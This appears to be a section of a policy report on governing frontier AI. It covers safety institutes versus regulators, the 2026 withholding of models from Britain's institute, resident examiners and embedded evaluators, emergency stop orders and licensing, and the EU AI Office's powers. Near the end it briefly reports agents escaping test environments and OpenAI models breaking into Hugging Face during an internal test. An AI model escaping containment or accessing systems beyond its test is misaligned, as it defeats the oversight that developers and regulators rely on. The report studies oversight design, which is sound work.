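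The best argument for letting a regulator do research is that good researchers want to do it, and a body that only reads other people's reports will struggle to attract them. A regulator could let reviewers spend part of the week researching test methods, as long as it doesn't judge them by the number of papers they publish.

Araujo and colleagues also collect criticisms of the institutes. Some analysts thought they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, or neglected issues like fairness and competitiveness. Others worried that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. In Britain, people have cited this closeness as a reason to keep the institute out of regulation.

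### Whether Britain's institute should become the regulator

In September 2024 the British government was preparing an AI bill, and Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) set out a position on what the safety institute should become. (The Tony Blair Institute is a think tank founded by the former prime minister.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The safety institute is valuable because people respect its technical expertise and regard it as independent.
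2. Its work depends on a collaborative relationship with the developers.
3. Regulatory powers would undermine this trusted position.
4. What the country mostly needs from the institute is better science, because nobody yet knows how to evaluate these systems well or what binding rules should require.
5. Others can do the enforcing, either existing regulators or, for a time, ministers acting on the institute's evidence.
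6. The institute should therefore become an independent body with a basis in statute, but not a regulator.

The paper accepts that a new regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, and that setting one up would probably take several years.

The premise about science was reasonable in 2024, when the paper could describe the security risks from current models as limited. The break-ins of 2026 make it much harder to argue that enforcement can wait, but they don't show that the institute should be the regulator.

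The premise about enforcement is hard to reconcile with the premises about trust. Under the proposal, the institute would monitor developers' compliance and publish its findings, which ministers could use to impose penalties. A developer with an embarrassing test result would have almost as much reason to withhold it as if the institute could issue fines itself. The proposal would protect trust only if developers cared more about who imposes a penalty than about who supplies the evidence for it.

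People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. They have an obvious interest in an institute that can't punish them, but they are also well placed to know what would make their companies less open.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants much tighter limits on advanced AI, reaches the opposite conclusion. The steps in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* are these:

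1. AI that surpasses human intelligence could cause human extinction, as leading scientists and even company executives have warned.
2. British law contains no binding rules against this, and the developers' promises are voluntary.
3. A public body should therefore license developers before, during and after development.
4. The institute already exists to understand advanced AI and make it governable, and the government has promised to give it a basis in statute.
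5. The institute should therefore become that public body.

Someone could accept the first three steps and still want to create a new regulator. Only the fourth step supports choosing the safety institute instead, and that step is weaker than it looks. A statutory basis doesn't make a body a regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute wants the safety institute to have one so that it can stay independent.

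A better argument for ControlAI to make is that the people who can judge a frontier model already work at the institute, and that a new regulator might need years to find others. ControlAI doesn't answer the argument about trust either, but its plan suggests the reply that a developer needing a licence has to open its models whether or not it trusts the licensing body.

The licences would create another difficulty. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations. Data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and so would companies that build applications on a licensed model, although approval would be automatic if the application added no significant capability. A data centre just above the limit would need more than three years to train a model at the training threshold:

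10^25 operations ÷ 10^17 operations per second = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

The regulator would thus license many sites that could hardly train a frontier model on their own, plus an unknown number of application developers. ControlAI has a reason to include these sites, since a developer could combine several of them. But licensing so widely would compete with the slow examination of a few very capable models. Among the two groups' objections to each other's plans, this one seems at least as important as trust, and a new regulator issuing the same licences would face the same problem.

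### Trust and the blocked tests of 2026

The Tony Blair Institute's central claim, that access depends on trust, was tested in 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and that it published findings six days after the model was announced. No British law obliged Anthropic to share the model.

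On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official explained that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

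The block was not complete. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers. In October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

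The institute lost access even though trust between it and the developers had not broken down, and it regained access through talks between governments. So trust may be necessary for voluntary testing, but a foreign government can still block access within a week.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who concluded that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. Mandatory testing would help with some models but would have done little for Mythos 5.1. British law can normally do no more to a foreign developer than keep an untested model off the British market, and Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. The law would have real force if a developer wanted to sell its model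 in Britain. The developer would then lobby Washington for permission to share the model, instead of leaving the lobbying to a British minister.

Testers can also learn things through voluntary cooperation that would be hard to obtain through legal powers. The AI Security Institute credits OpenAI and Anthropic with giving it in-depth access for one series of tests, including tools and details of safeguards that they hadn't made public. A regulator could demand all of this by law, but it would have to know what to ask for. An engineer who volunteers that a particular filter fails on long conversations can save testers weeks, and it is hard to write a statute that requires this kind of help.

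The episode can't show whether regulatory powers would make developers less open, because the institute's powers never changed. But it weakens the argument that Britain must avoid such powers to keep its access, since it lost access without having them. The cautious course is to create a separate regulator, which a committee of MPs proposed in November (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*), and to give the institute a legal right to test models on the British market. That right would reduce developers' goodwill somewhat, but less than a power to fine would.

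### Australia's regulator and institute

Australia plans to divide the work between a new regulator and its existing AI Safety Institute, which would advise the regulator and carry out the independent assessments of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute describes its goals as testing and analysing new models, supporting regulators and agencies, and shaping safe AI development in Australia's interests. It has some specialists of its own and works with the national science agency and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

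Frontier developers that operate in Australia would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation and adapt to new standards. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not yet settled what an independent evaluation must include or how it will protect developers' secrets. The government also has not defined "serious risk", "incident" or "frontier AI company". Until it settles these points, it is unclear how much expertise the regulator will need of its own.

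The regulator needs some scientific expertise of its own, because a developer that faces a large penalty will dispute the institute's findings, and somebody at the regulator has to judge who is right. In a hypothetical case with five areas of risk, each needing at least two specialists so that no judgement depends on one person, the regulator would need at least ten specialists.

| Arrangement | Specialists at the institute | Specialists at the regulator | Total |
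|---|---|---|---|
| One body tests and enforces | – | 10 | 10 |
| Two bodies, with a regulator that has one specialist in each area | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Two bodies, with a fully staffed regulator | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Australia would need the extra five or ten people whether it supervised three developers or 30, so the split would cost a small country relatively more than it would cost the United States. Developers would also have to explain the same model twice. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional association, asked of the people who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" If they are scarce, the two bodies will compete to hire them, and the regulator may lose because most researchers find testing a new model more interesting than preparing a penalty notice.

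Some of this duplication is useful, because a specialist at the regulator who repeats part of the institute's work may catch a mistake, much as ARI's second examiner would. The bodies could also lend each other staff, although a specialist who had tested a model at the institute shouldn't then judge that test for the regulator.

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested ways to operate with fewer staff. Its final report, as described in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), envisages evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Developers that train abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes. This would save Australia a lot of work, because foreign institutes could place their own people in the developers' offices. But Australia would then depend on those institutes' access, which Britain's experience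 that autumn suggests is risky.

The committee also recommends a rule that would partly address the problem of trust. When developers are required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to impose a penalty, though they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The rule protects candour whichever body receives the information, so if it works, a government has less need to separate the institute from the regulator for the sake of trust, and could save the cost of a second team. In practice, it may be hard to prove that an investigation was independent once the regulator has read the developer's report.

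The institute's position within government is also a concern, because it is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources while the government is trying to persuade AI companies to train their models in Australia. An official who found a serious fault in a model could be reporting it to people who hope that its developer will build a data centre there. The government believes that having models trained in Australia would give its authorities more access and influence, and it may be right.

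### Promoting the industry

Promoting an industry can conflict with regulating its safety, as it did most famously in nuclear power. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and ensure that it was safe. In 1971, small-scale experiments in Idaho raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating reactor core. The commission issued interim rules that allowed licensing to continue. At hearings that began the next year, several scientists from its own laboratories testified that they didn't trust the evidence behind those rules. A 1974 law abolished the commission, gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moved development to a separate agency.

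The separation only partly solved the problem. Congress had removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but many of the same people stayed. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator. It also found that the regulator was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it neglected wider questions of safety.

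The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and the well leaked for nearly three months. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that revenue had come to dominate the agency's work. By October 2011 the department had divided leasing, revenue collection and safety among three bodies. But the commission also found that the agency's safety staff lacked money and training for deepwater drilling, so they might have missed the same faults even if the agency had had no stake in revenue.

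In Britain, the Department of Energy was responsible both for North Sea oil production and for safety on the platforms. A committee reviewed this arrangement in 1980 and recommended keeping it, though its two trade union members disagreed. The department's inspectors visited Piper Alpha only weeks before the fire of 1988, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry found their inspections superficial. Offshore safety moved to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991, and the duty to write safety cases followed in 1992. It is very difficult to say how much of any later improvement came from the transfer, because safety cases were introduced at about the same time and the disaster had also alarmed the oil companies.

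All three cases are well known because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor sample for judging how often the conflict causes disasters. The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation as well as police it until 1996, when Congress changed its mandate after a fatal airline crash in Florida. Flying became far safer in the decades when the agency had both duties, so promoting an industry evidently doesn't always ruin safety. Ending the promotion doesn't guarantee safety either, since the failures over the 737 MAX came more than 20 years after the change.

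Even without proof that promotion causes disasters, a modest chance that it would soften a regulator's judgement is enough reason to keep it out of the remit, because a legislature loses little by moving it elsewhere. A frontier AI regulator could still fulfil its purpose if nobody promoted AI, and a business ministry can do that work at least as well. Promotion also uses few of the facts that reviewers need, so it is easy to separate from regulation. Separating testing, by contrast, means paying for the same expertise twice.

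The harder cases are those in which a regulator's remit includes promotion under another name. Many British regulators already have a legal duty to consider economic growth when they use their powers, and ministers could extend this duty to an AI regulator without calling it promotion. The British government also expected its safety institute to "pave the way for increased adoption" of advanced AI by making it safer. Wider adoption is fine as a result of good work, since people buy more of a product they trust. But if ministers judged a regulator by how quickly companies adopt AI, its staff would have a reason to approve a doubtful safety case.

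A government may also want to use the models itself. On 5 June 2026 a US directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). An official who tests a model for such a government might hesitate to recommend a safeguard that also restricts military use of the model. Moving promotion to a business ministry would not remove this pressure. A statute could make safety the regulator's only purpose and require ministers to publish any instruction to the regulator to consider growth or the government's own use of a model.

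## Deciding acceptable risk, inspecting developers and stopping a model

Even a regulator whose only purpose is safety needs to know how much risk to tolerate, because nobody can show that a capable model is perfectly safe. Someone has to set a limit, check whether each developer stays within it, and act when one doesn't. These tasks call for different kinds of authority, though debates about regulation often treat them as one. Setting the limit means making a choice on behalf of everyone a model might harm. Checking whether developers stay within it takes expertise and access, and stopping a model takes legal power.

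### Why an estimate doesn't settle the decision

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A developer wants to release a model that is very good at hacking. The country's AI safety institute tests it and can't give a single figure for the risk, so it reports three possibilities.

| True risk per year | How likely the institute thinks this is |
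|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 60% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

The average, weighted by likelihood, is about 1 in 8,650. Even if everyone accepts these numbers, whether the model passes depends on how one reads the limit.

| How to read the limit | Result |
|---|---|
| The most likely figure must be within it | Passes easily |
| The average must be within it | Fails narrowly |
| The institute must be at least 80% sure that the true figure is within it | Passes, at 90% |
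| The institute must be at least 95% sure | Fails |

The two readings differ in how much weight they give to an unlikely disaster, so the institute has no technical reason to prefer one. Another month of tests might rule out the worst possibility, which would bring the average down to about 1 in 58,000. Waiting looks sensible if the developer would lose only a month's sales, but less so if hospitals need the model to fix security holes in their software before attackers find them.

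A risk limit of 1 in 10,000 could apply to each model or to all models combined. If six developers each release four models a year, and each model just meets the limit, the combined risk is about 1 in 400 per year. A public that would accept 1 in 10,000 may not accept that. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to specify which models it covers and how sure the regulator must be that it is met.

Real estimates would be much rougher than these. Nuclear operators carry out regular, extensive risk assessments, but *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) warned that AI risk management could easily take decades to mature. As a partial remedy, Karnofsky proposes that companies adopt rough "if a model can do this, we will do that" commitments early and revise them often. A government could set its risk limit as a probability and let the regulator translate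 it into such thresholds. The translation would involve much guesswork, which is a reason to publish it.

### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Britain has no such limit. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. The table sorts them by act, which the committee doesn't do.

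| Act | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Setting the limit | No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds |
| Finding out | No statutory power to get access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no required safety evidence before release; no mandatory incident reporting; weak protection for whistleblowers |
| Acting | No power to restrict or halt deployment; weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company; weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; inadequate liability and redress |

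Half of the gaps concern obtaining information, so a British regulator that could impose any penalty would still know very little without the developers' help. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But they apply different thresholds, and each judges whether its own models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL).

The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. The regulator could demand independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service. A material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

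This division is sensible, but the hacking model shows where it could go wrong. The institute would report its three possibilities, and the ministers' limit wouldn't specify which reading applies. The regulator would have to choose, so in practice it would be setting the limit itself. Ministers can avoid this only by defining the limit more precisely than they usually prefer.

### Experts or ministers

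Some people would let the regulator decide how much risk is acceptable. A panel of experts would understand the numbers, could revise them every few months, and wouldn't face an election. A minister who has just persuaded a developer to build a data centre has a reason to find that developer's risks acceptable. Many governments accepted a similar argument when they handed control of interest rates to central banks, because politicians were tempted to cut rates before elections.

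Experts have also set safety limits before. British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" but gives no numerical limits. The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, has supplied some. It has long treated a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industry should impose on a member of the public. It has also proposed treating a chance above 1 in 5,000 per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable.

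The democratic reply is that experts can tell people how large a risk is, but expertise gives nobody the right to impose it on them. A biologist has no special knowledge of how many deaths a faster cancer drug is worth. If the public dislikes a minister's answer, it can vote the government out, whereas a panel with fixed terms may stay for years. Burnham agrees, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", according to 10 Downing Street. Some developers also agree, at least in public. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a television interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making these decisions. OpenAI has called for democratically accountable standards, including rules on when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current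 legislative*.

The example of central banks supports the democratic side more than it first appears to. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. A similar arrangement for AI would have ministers decide how much risk is acceptable and the regulator set the thresholds and tests.

British climate law offers a way to protect ministers' decisions about acceptable risk from short-term pressure. An independent committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions, and a government that sets a different one has to publish its reasons. Under a similar rule for AI risk, ministers could still choose a laxer limit than the experts recommend, but they would have to explain why publicly. An AI law would also need a default limit, such as the experts' recommendation, in case ministers avoid choosing one.

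### Examiners who stay

Checking whether a developer is within the limit used to mean testing a model shortly before its release, but much of the danger now arises earlier, inside the company. According to Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that found the ten gaps, the AI Security Institute told Burnham in late November that developers are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). An inspector who visits once a year could miss a whole generation of models.

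Bank regulators faced a similar problem, since a bank can become unsafe in weeks, and they responded with continuous supervision. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Supervisors can ask to see almost any document and decide what to look at next. They spend most of their time on the bank's regular internal reports, some of them daily, and meet its staff at every level from the board down. They mainly check whether the bank manages its risks well and examine individual decisions only when something looks odd. They typically ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision.

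Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would have a standing team examine each developer. In *The Frontier Scenario*, ARI imagines a team of 10 to 12 examiners working permanently at a fictional company called Unicorn AI. They read the company's evaluation results, reports from staff who try to break its safeguards, and records of who raised which concern with whom. They don't approve research plans or product decisions. After two years they know which tests are rigorous, so the lead examiner asks why when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes only two.

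Separate specialists from a national laboratory test the models, each team covering one kind of risk at every developer. Unicorn gives notice 45 days before its staff start using a new model, and the specialists get 30 days with a version without safeguards. They find that the model has crossed a hacking threshold, though the company's own tests had put it just below. The lead examiner sends a letter, and Unicorn has seven days to answer with a plan. The company's own safety framework bars its staff from using the model in the meantime.

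The plan's supporters wrote this scenario, so the examiners notice every change and Unicorn never hides anything. It still shows why residents and visiting testers need each other. A tester can discover that a model is more dangerous than the company thought, but only someone who knows the company can tell that it skipped a test. Unicorn is the twelfth company under the law in the scenario, so the resident teams alone would need 120 to 144 people.

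The examiners can work at the company's offices or the regulator's. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the power stations, while British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. For AI, working on site matters most when examiners need to study the internals of a model whose weights are too valuable to copy elsewhere.

#### Capture and its remedies

An examiner who spends years with one company may hope for a much better-paid job there, or may come to see things as its engineers do. Continuous supervision makes this kind of capture more likely than occasional inspection does. Examiners have a lot of discretion and work mostly in confidence, so outsiders rarely notice when an examiner has been lenient.

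In a 2025 paper on supervising frontier AI developers, Peter Wills collected remedies from other industries. Regulators can move examiners to a different company at least every five years and make them wait several years before working for a company they supervised. They can have a second agency supervise the same company, or appoint a devil's advocate. They can also examine the same question at every company at the same time.

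Each of these measures has a drawback. Rotation loses the knowledge that justified a permanent team. A long wait before joining a developer will put off many good candidates, because there are so few frontier developers to work for. Examining the same question at every developer seems the most worthwhile. If five developers spend six weeks on a hacking evaluation and the other spends two, an examiner will find the difference hard to excuse, however much they like the people there. Comparing developers also helps with a weakness exposed by the 2008 financial crisis, in which supervisors who knew their own bank well missed dangers that arose between banks.

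### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 30 November he made this one of five rules for a federal law, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe:

- Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
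- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models.
- If a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds and its safeguards had not kept up, the government could block its training or use.

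Anthropic has started doing some of this voluntarily. It plans to try a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. METR staff already work inside the company. Anthropic has compared their role with that of resident bank inspectors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

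Unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners and set the terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models, and SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. As thezvi points out, this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

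Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another problem. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, though the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic's own policy framework from June proposes a better arrangement, in which a system would rate evaluators and assign them to companies. The Decoder reports that the proposal is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

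In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer and predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Krell is right that six is few, but the team ARI imagines is at most twice as large. The bigger difference is that a government team would have legal authority and the support of the specialist testers.

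In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would judge the risk assessments and with what consequences. The post points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its real policy. Resident examiners would be a good answer to this, since they could see which document the staff actually use, but somebody would still have to act on what they saw.

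### Ways to stop a model

The consequences of an order to stop depend on what is being stopped. Pausing a training run leaves expensive chips idle, but the developer can save its work and resume. Delaying a release loses the developer sales. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks already use may itself cause harm, so a regulator will hesitate to do it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no order can bring them back. Stopping a model is therefore easiest and least disruptive early on, when the evidence against it is weakest.

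#### ARI's emergency order

ARI proposes an emergency power for dangers that the standards in force didn't foresee. It would work like this:

1. A senior official whose office the statute names, with technical advice, orders a developer to halt development, internal use or release. The order can also require particular safeguards or recall a model from service.
2. The order takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.
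3. If the government does ask, the order stays in force while the court considers the case quickly. It lapses if the court hasn't ruled within a fixed period.
4. The court may uphold the order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the developer can appeal.

Seventy-two hours gives the government's scientists very little time to turn a worrying test result into a case that a judge can follow. An order issued on a Friday evening would expire on Monday evening. The scientists could meet that deadline with help from examiners who already know the company, but would often fail without it. The standard of proof, "substantial evidence", may be less strict than it sounds. In American administrative law, it usually means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if another reasonable person wouldn't.

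The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. The hacking model in the earlier example has a 10% chance of being very dangerous, but no attack is under way and one may never happen. The model could therefore exceed the ordinary limit without qualifying for an emergency order.

ARI argues that the emergency power should rarely be necessary. Each safety framework would have to state when the developer must stop, and if the government and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until they resolved the dispute. This gives the regulator a lot of leverage, because every day of delay costs the developer money. It also gives the developer a strong reason to write lenient stopping conditions, so the arrangement depends heavily on the federal minimum standards.

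#### Licensing before release

Under licensing, a developer can't release a model, or perhaps even train it, until the regulator agrees. Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that Amodei compared AI models with aircraft in June and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that fails mandatory tests. Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights suggested high-risk AI systems could need approval before release or use.

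These arrangements differ most when the regulator is slow or unsure.

| Arrangement | If the regulator does nothing | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The model stays unreleased | The developer shows that it is safe enough |
| Timed test, as at Unicorn | The developer may go ahead after 30 days | The government finds a problem |
| ARI's emergency order | The order lapses after 72 hours | The government shows present or imminent severe harm |
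| Anthropic's draft bill | The model stays in use | The government persuades a judge before anything stops |

Licensing suits risks of irreversible harm. If a developer wants to publish the weights of the hacking model, for example, and the regulator needs two more weeks to test it, the regulator should get that time. ARI's scenario lets evaluators request extra time in writing, but only for good cause, and a busy team might miss the deadline.

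But a regulator that issues licences will be blamed for every disaster and very little for delays, so it may become far too cautious. Rich companies can also bear the cost of a licence more easily than newcomers, who might have built something safer. A test with a deadline forces the government to work promptly. Morgan Plummer, who wrote ARI's scenario, defends the deadline by arguing that a required review without a timetable is an indefinite hold, which is a fair description of what some developers faced in Washington in 2026.

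A legislature could use both licences and timed tests. A developer would need a licence to publish a model's weights, because they cannot be recalled once released. A model that stays on the developer's own computers could go through a timed test instead, since the regulator could still withdraw it.

#### Stopping a foreign model

The British government doubts that a national power to stop models would help. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that in December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said Britain might lose access to American models if it forced developers by law to allow testing. He said it would be bad to have rules and "no one to regulate". The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

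Reynolds is right that a British order couldn't halt a training run in Texas, but Britain can regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A developer could respond by withdrawing its models from Britain, though it would then lose a large market. Britain would be in a stronger position if several countries adopted the same rule together.

### Whether enforcement is core

The simplest argument for treating enforcement as a core function is that a regulator's findings have no effect without it. When the White House considered having intelligence officials review new models without necessarily being able to block them, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The possibility of punishment also improves the review itself, because developers answer an examiner's questions more fully when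 refusing could lead to an order.

But this shows only that somebody must enforce, which could be a court, a minister or another agency. American aviation has separated investigation from enforcement for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't issue rules or fines, which are left to the Federal Aviation Administration. The Board has no rules of its own to defend, so it can criticise the regulator freely. Companies and witnesses may also be more open with it because its reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

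The drawback of this arrangement is delay. After a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 in July 1996 and killed 230 people, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended filling tanks with a gas that doesn't burn. The Federal Aviation Administration didn't require measures to make such tanks less flammable until 2008. The technology took time to develop, so reluctance doesn't explain all of the delay, but 12 years would be far too long to wait in AI.

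Putting both jobs in one body doesn't guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified problems but had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. They didn't use the powers they had in time. An enforcement body that had to respond to each warning within a week might have done better.

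The handover test suggests splitting enforcement by urgency. A temporary stop has to follow a technical finding quickly, and another agency would first need to learn what the examiners already know. The regulator that reviews the safety case should therefore be able to refuse it, withdraw acceptance and halt a model temporarily. Fines and prosecutions concern past events, so a court or another agency has time to study the evidence. Leaving penalties to those bodies may also help, because employees will speak more openly to an examiner who isn't collecting evidence for a fine.

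If a legislature prefers to keep all enforcement outside the regulator, it could limit the damage by setting a deadline. The regulator would send its finding to the enforcing body, which would have, say, three days to stop the model or publish its reasons for not doing so. If it did neither, the model would stop automatically.

Ministers might also want the right to overrule a stop, for instance when a hospital system depends on the model. That would be consistent with letting them decide how much risk the public should accept. But a minister who overrules the regulator should have to tell Parliament which risk the government is accepting, and for how long.

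## What existing regulators are charged with and can staff

The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to being able to both judge a developer's safety argument and stop a model quickly. California and New York have given public offices much narrower duties, and the US federal government relies on an institute that has no powers. None of these bodies is required to decide whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, and the EU unit that could do so has about 37 people.

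### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that grow stronger step by step:

- Information: the office can demand technical documents, model reports and other evidence that a developer complies with the law.
- Model access: if the documents aren't enough, or a panel of scientists warns of a large-scale risk, the office can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The developer must give them access, which can include source code.
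- Measures: the office can order a developer to comply or to reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
- Fines: the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Refusing to provide information or access can also lead to a fine. Christoph puts the maximum at 1%, but Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same 3% maximum, as the Croatian news site tportal reports. Before ordering anything, the office can discuss the problem with the developer and accept a promise to fix it, which the Commission can make legally binding.

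The office has started with the mildest of these powers, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

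On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. This is disappointing for a body with such strong powers. But Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and a regulator can't obtain records that the companies didn't keep.

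The law may also miss some dangerous models, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before releasing them on the market. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so it isn't clear how far the office's powers would have applied to them at the time.

### How close the EU's documents come to a safety case

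Most leading developers have signed the EU's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories and that Meta has refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

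One of the two main documents that signatories send the office is a safety framework for the whole company. A template by METR has headings for the four risks the code specifies (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation), how the company decides which risks to accept, safety margins, and serious incidents. A developer could complete the template without arguing that any particular model is safe.

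The other document, the model report, is much closer to a safety case. The code requires the developer to justify in detail why the risks from one model are acceptable, and to identify the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also contains the test results and any reports by outside evaluators. This covers most of what the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had wanted, including the conditions for reopening the case. But the code doesn't require the developer to set out claims and sub-claims and link each one to its evidence, so a reviewer may have to reconstruct the argument before assessing it.

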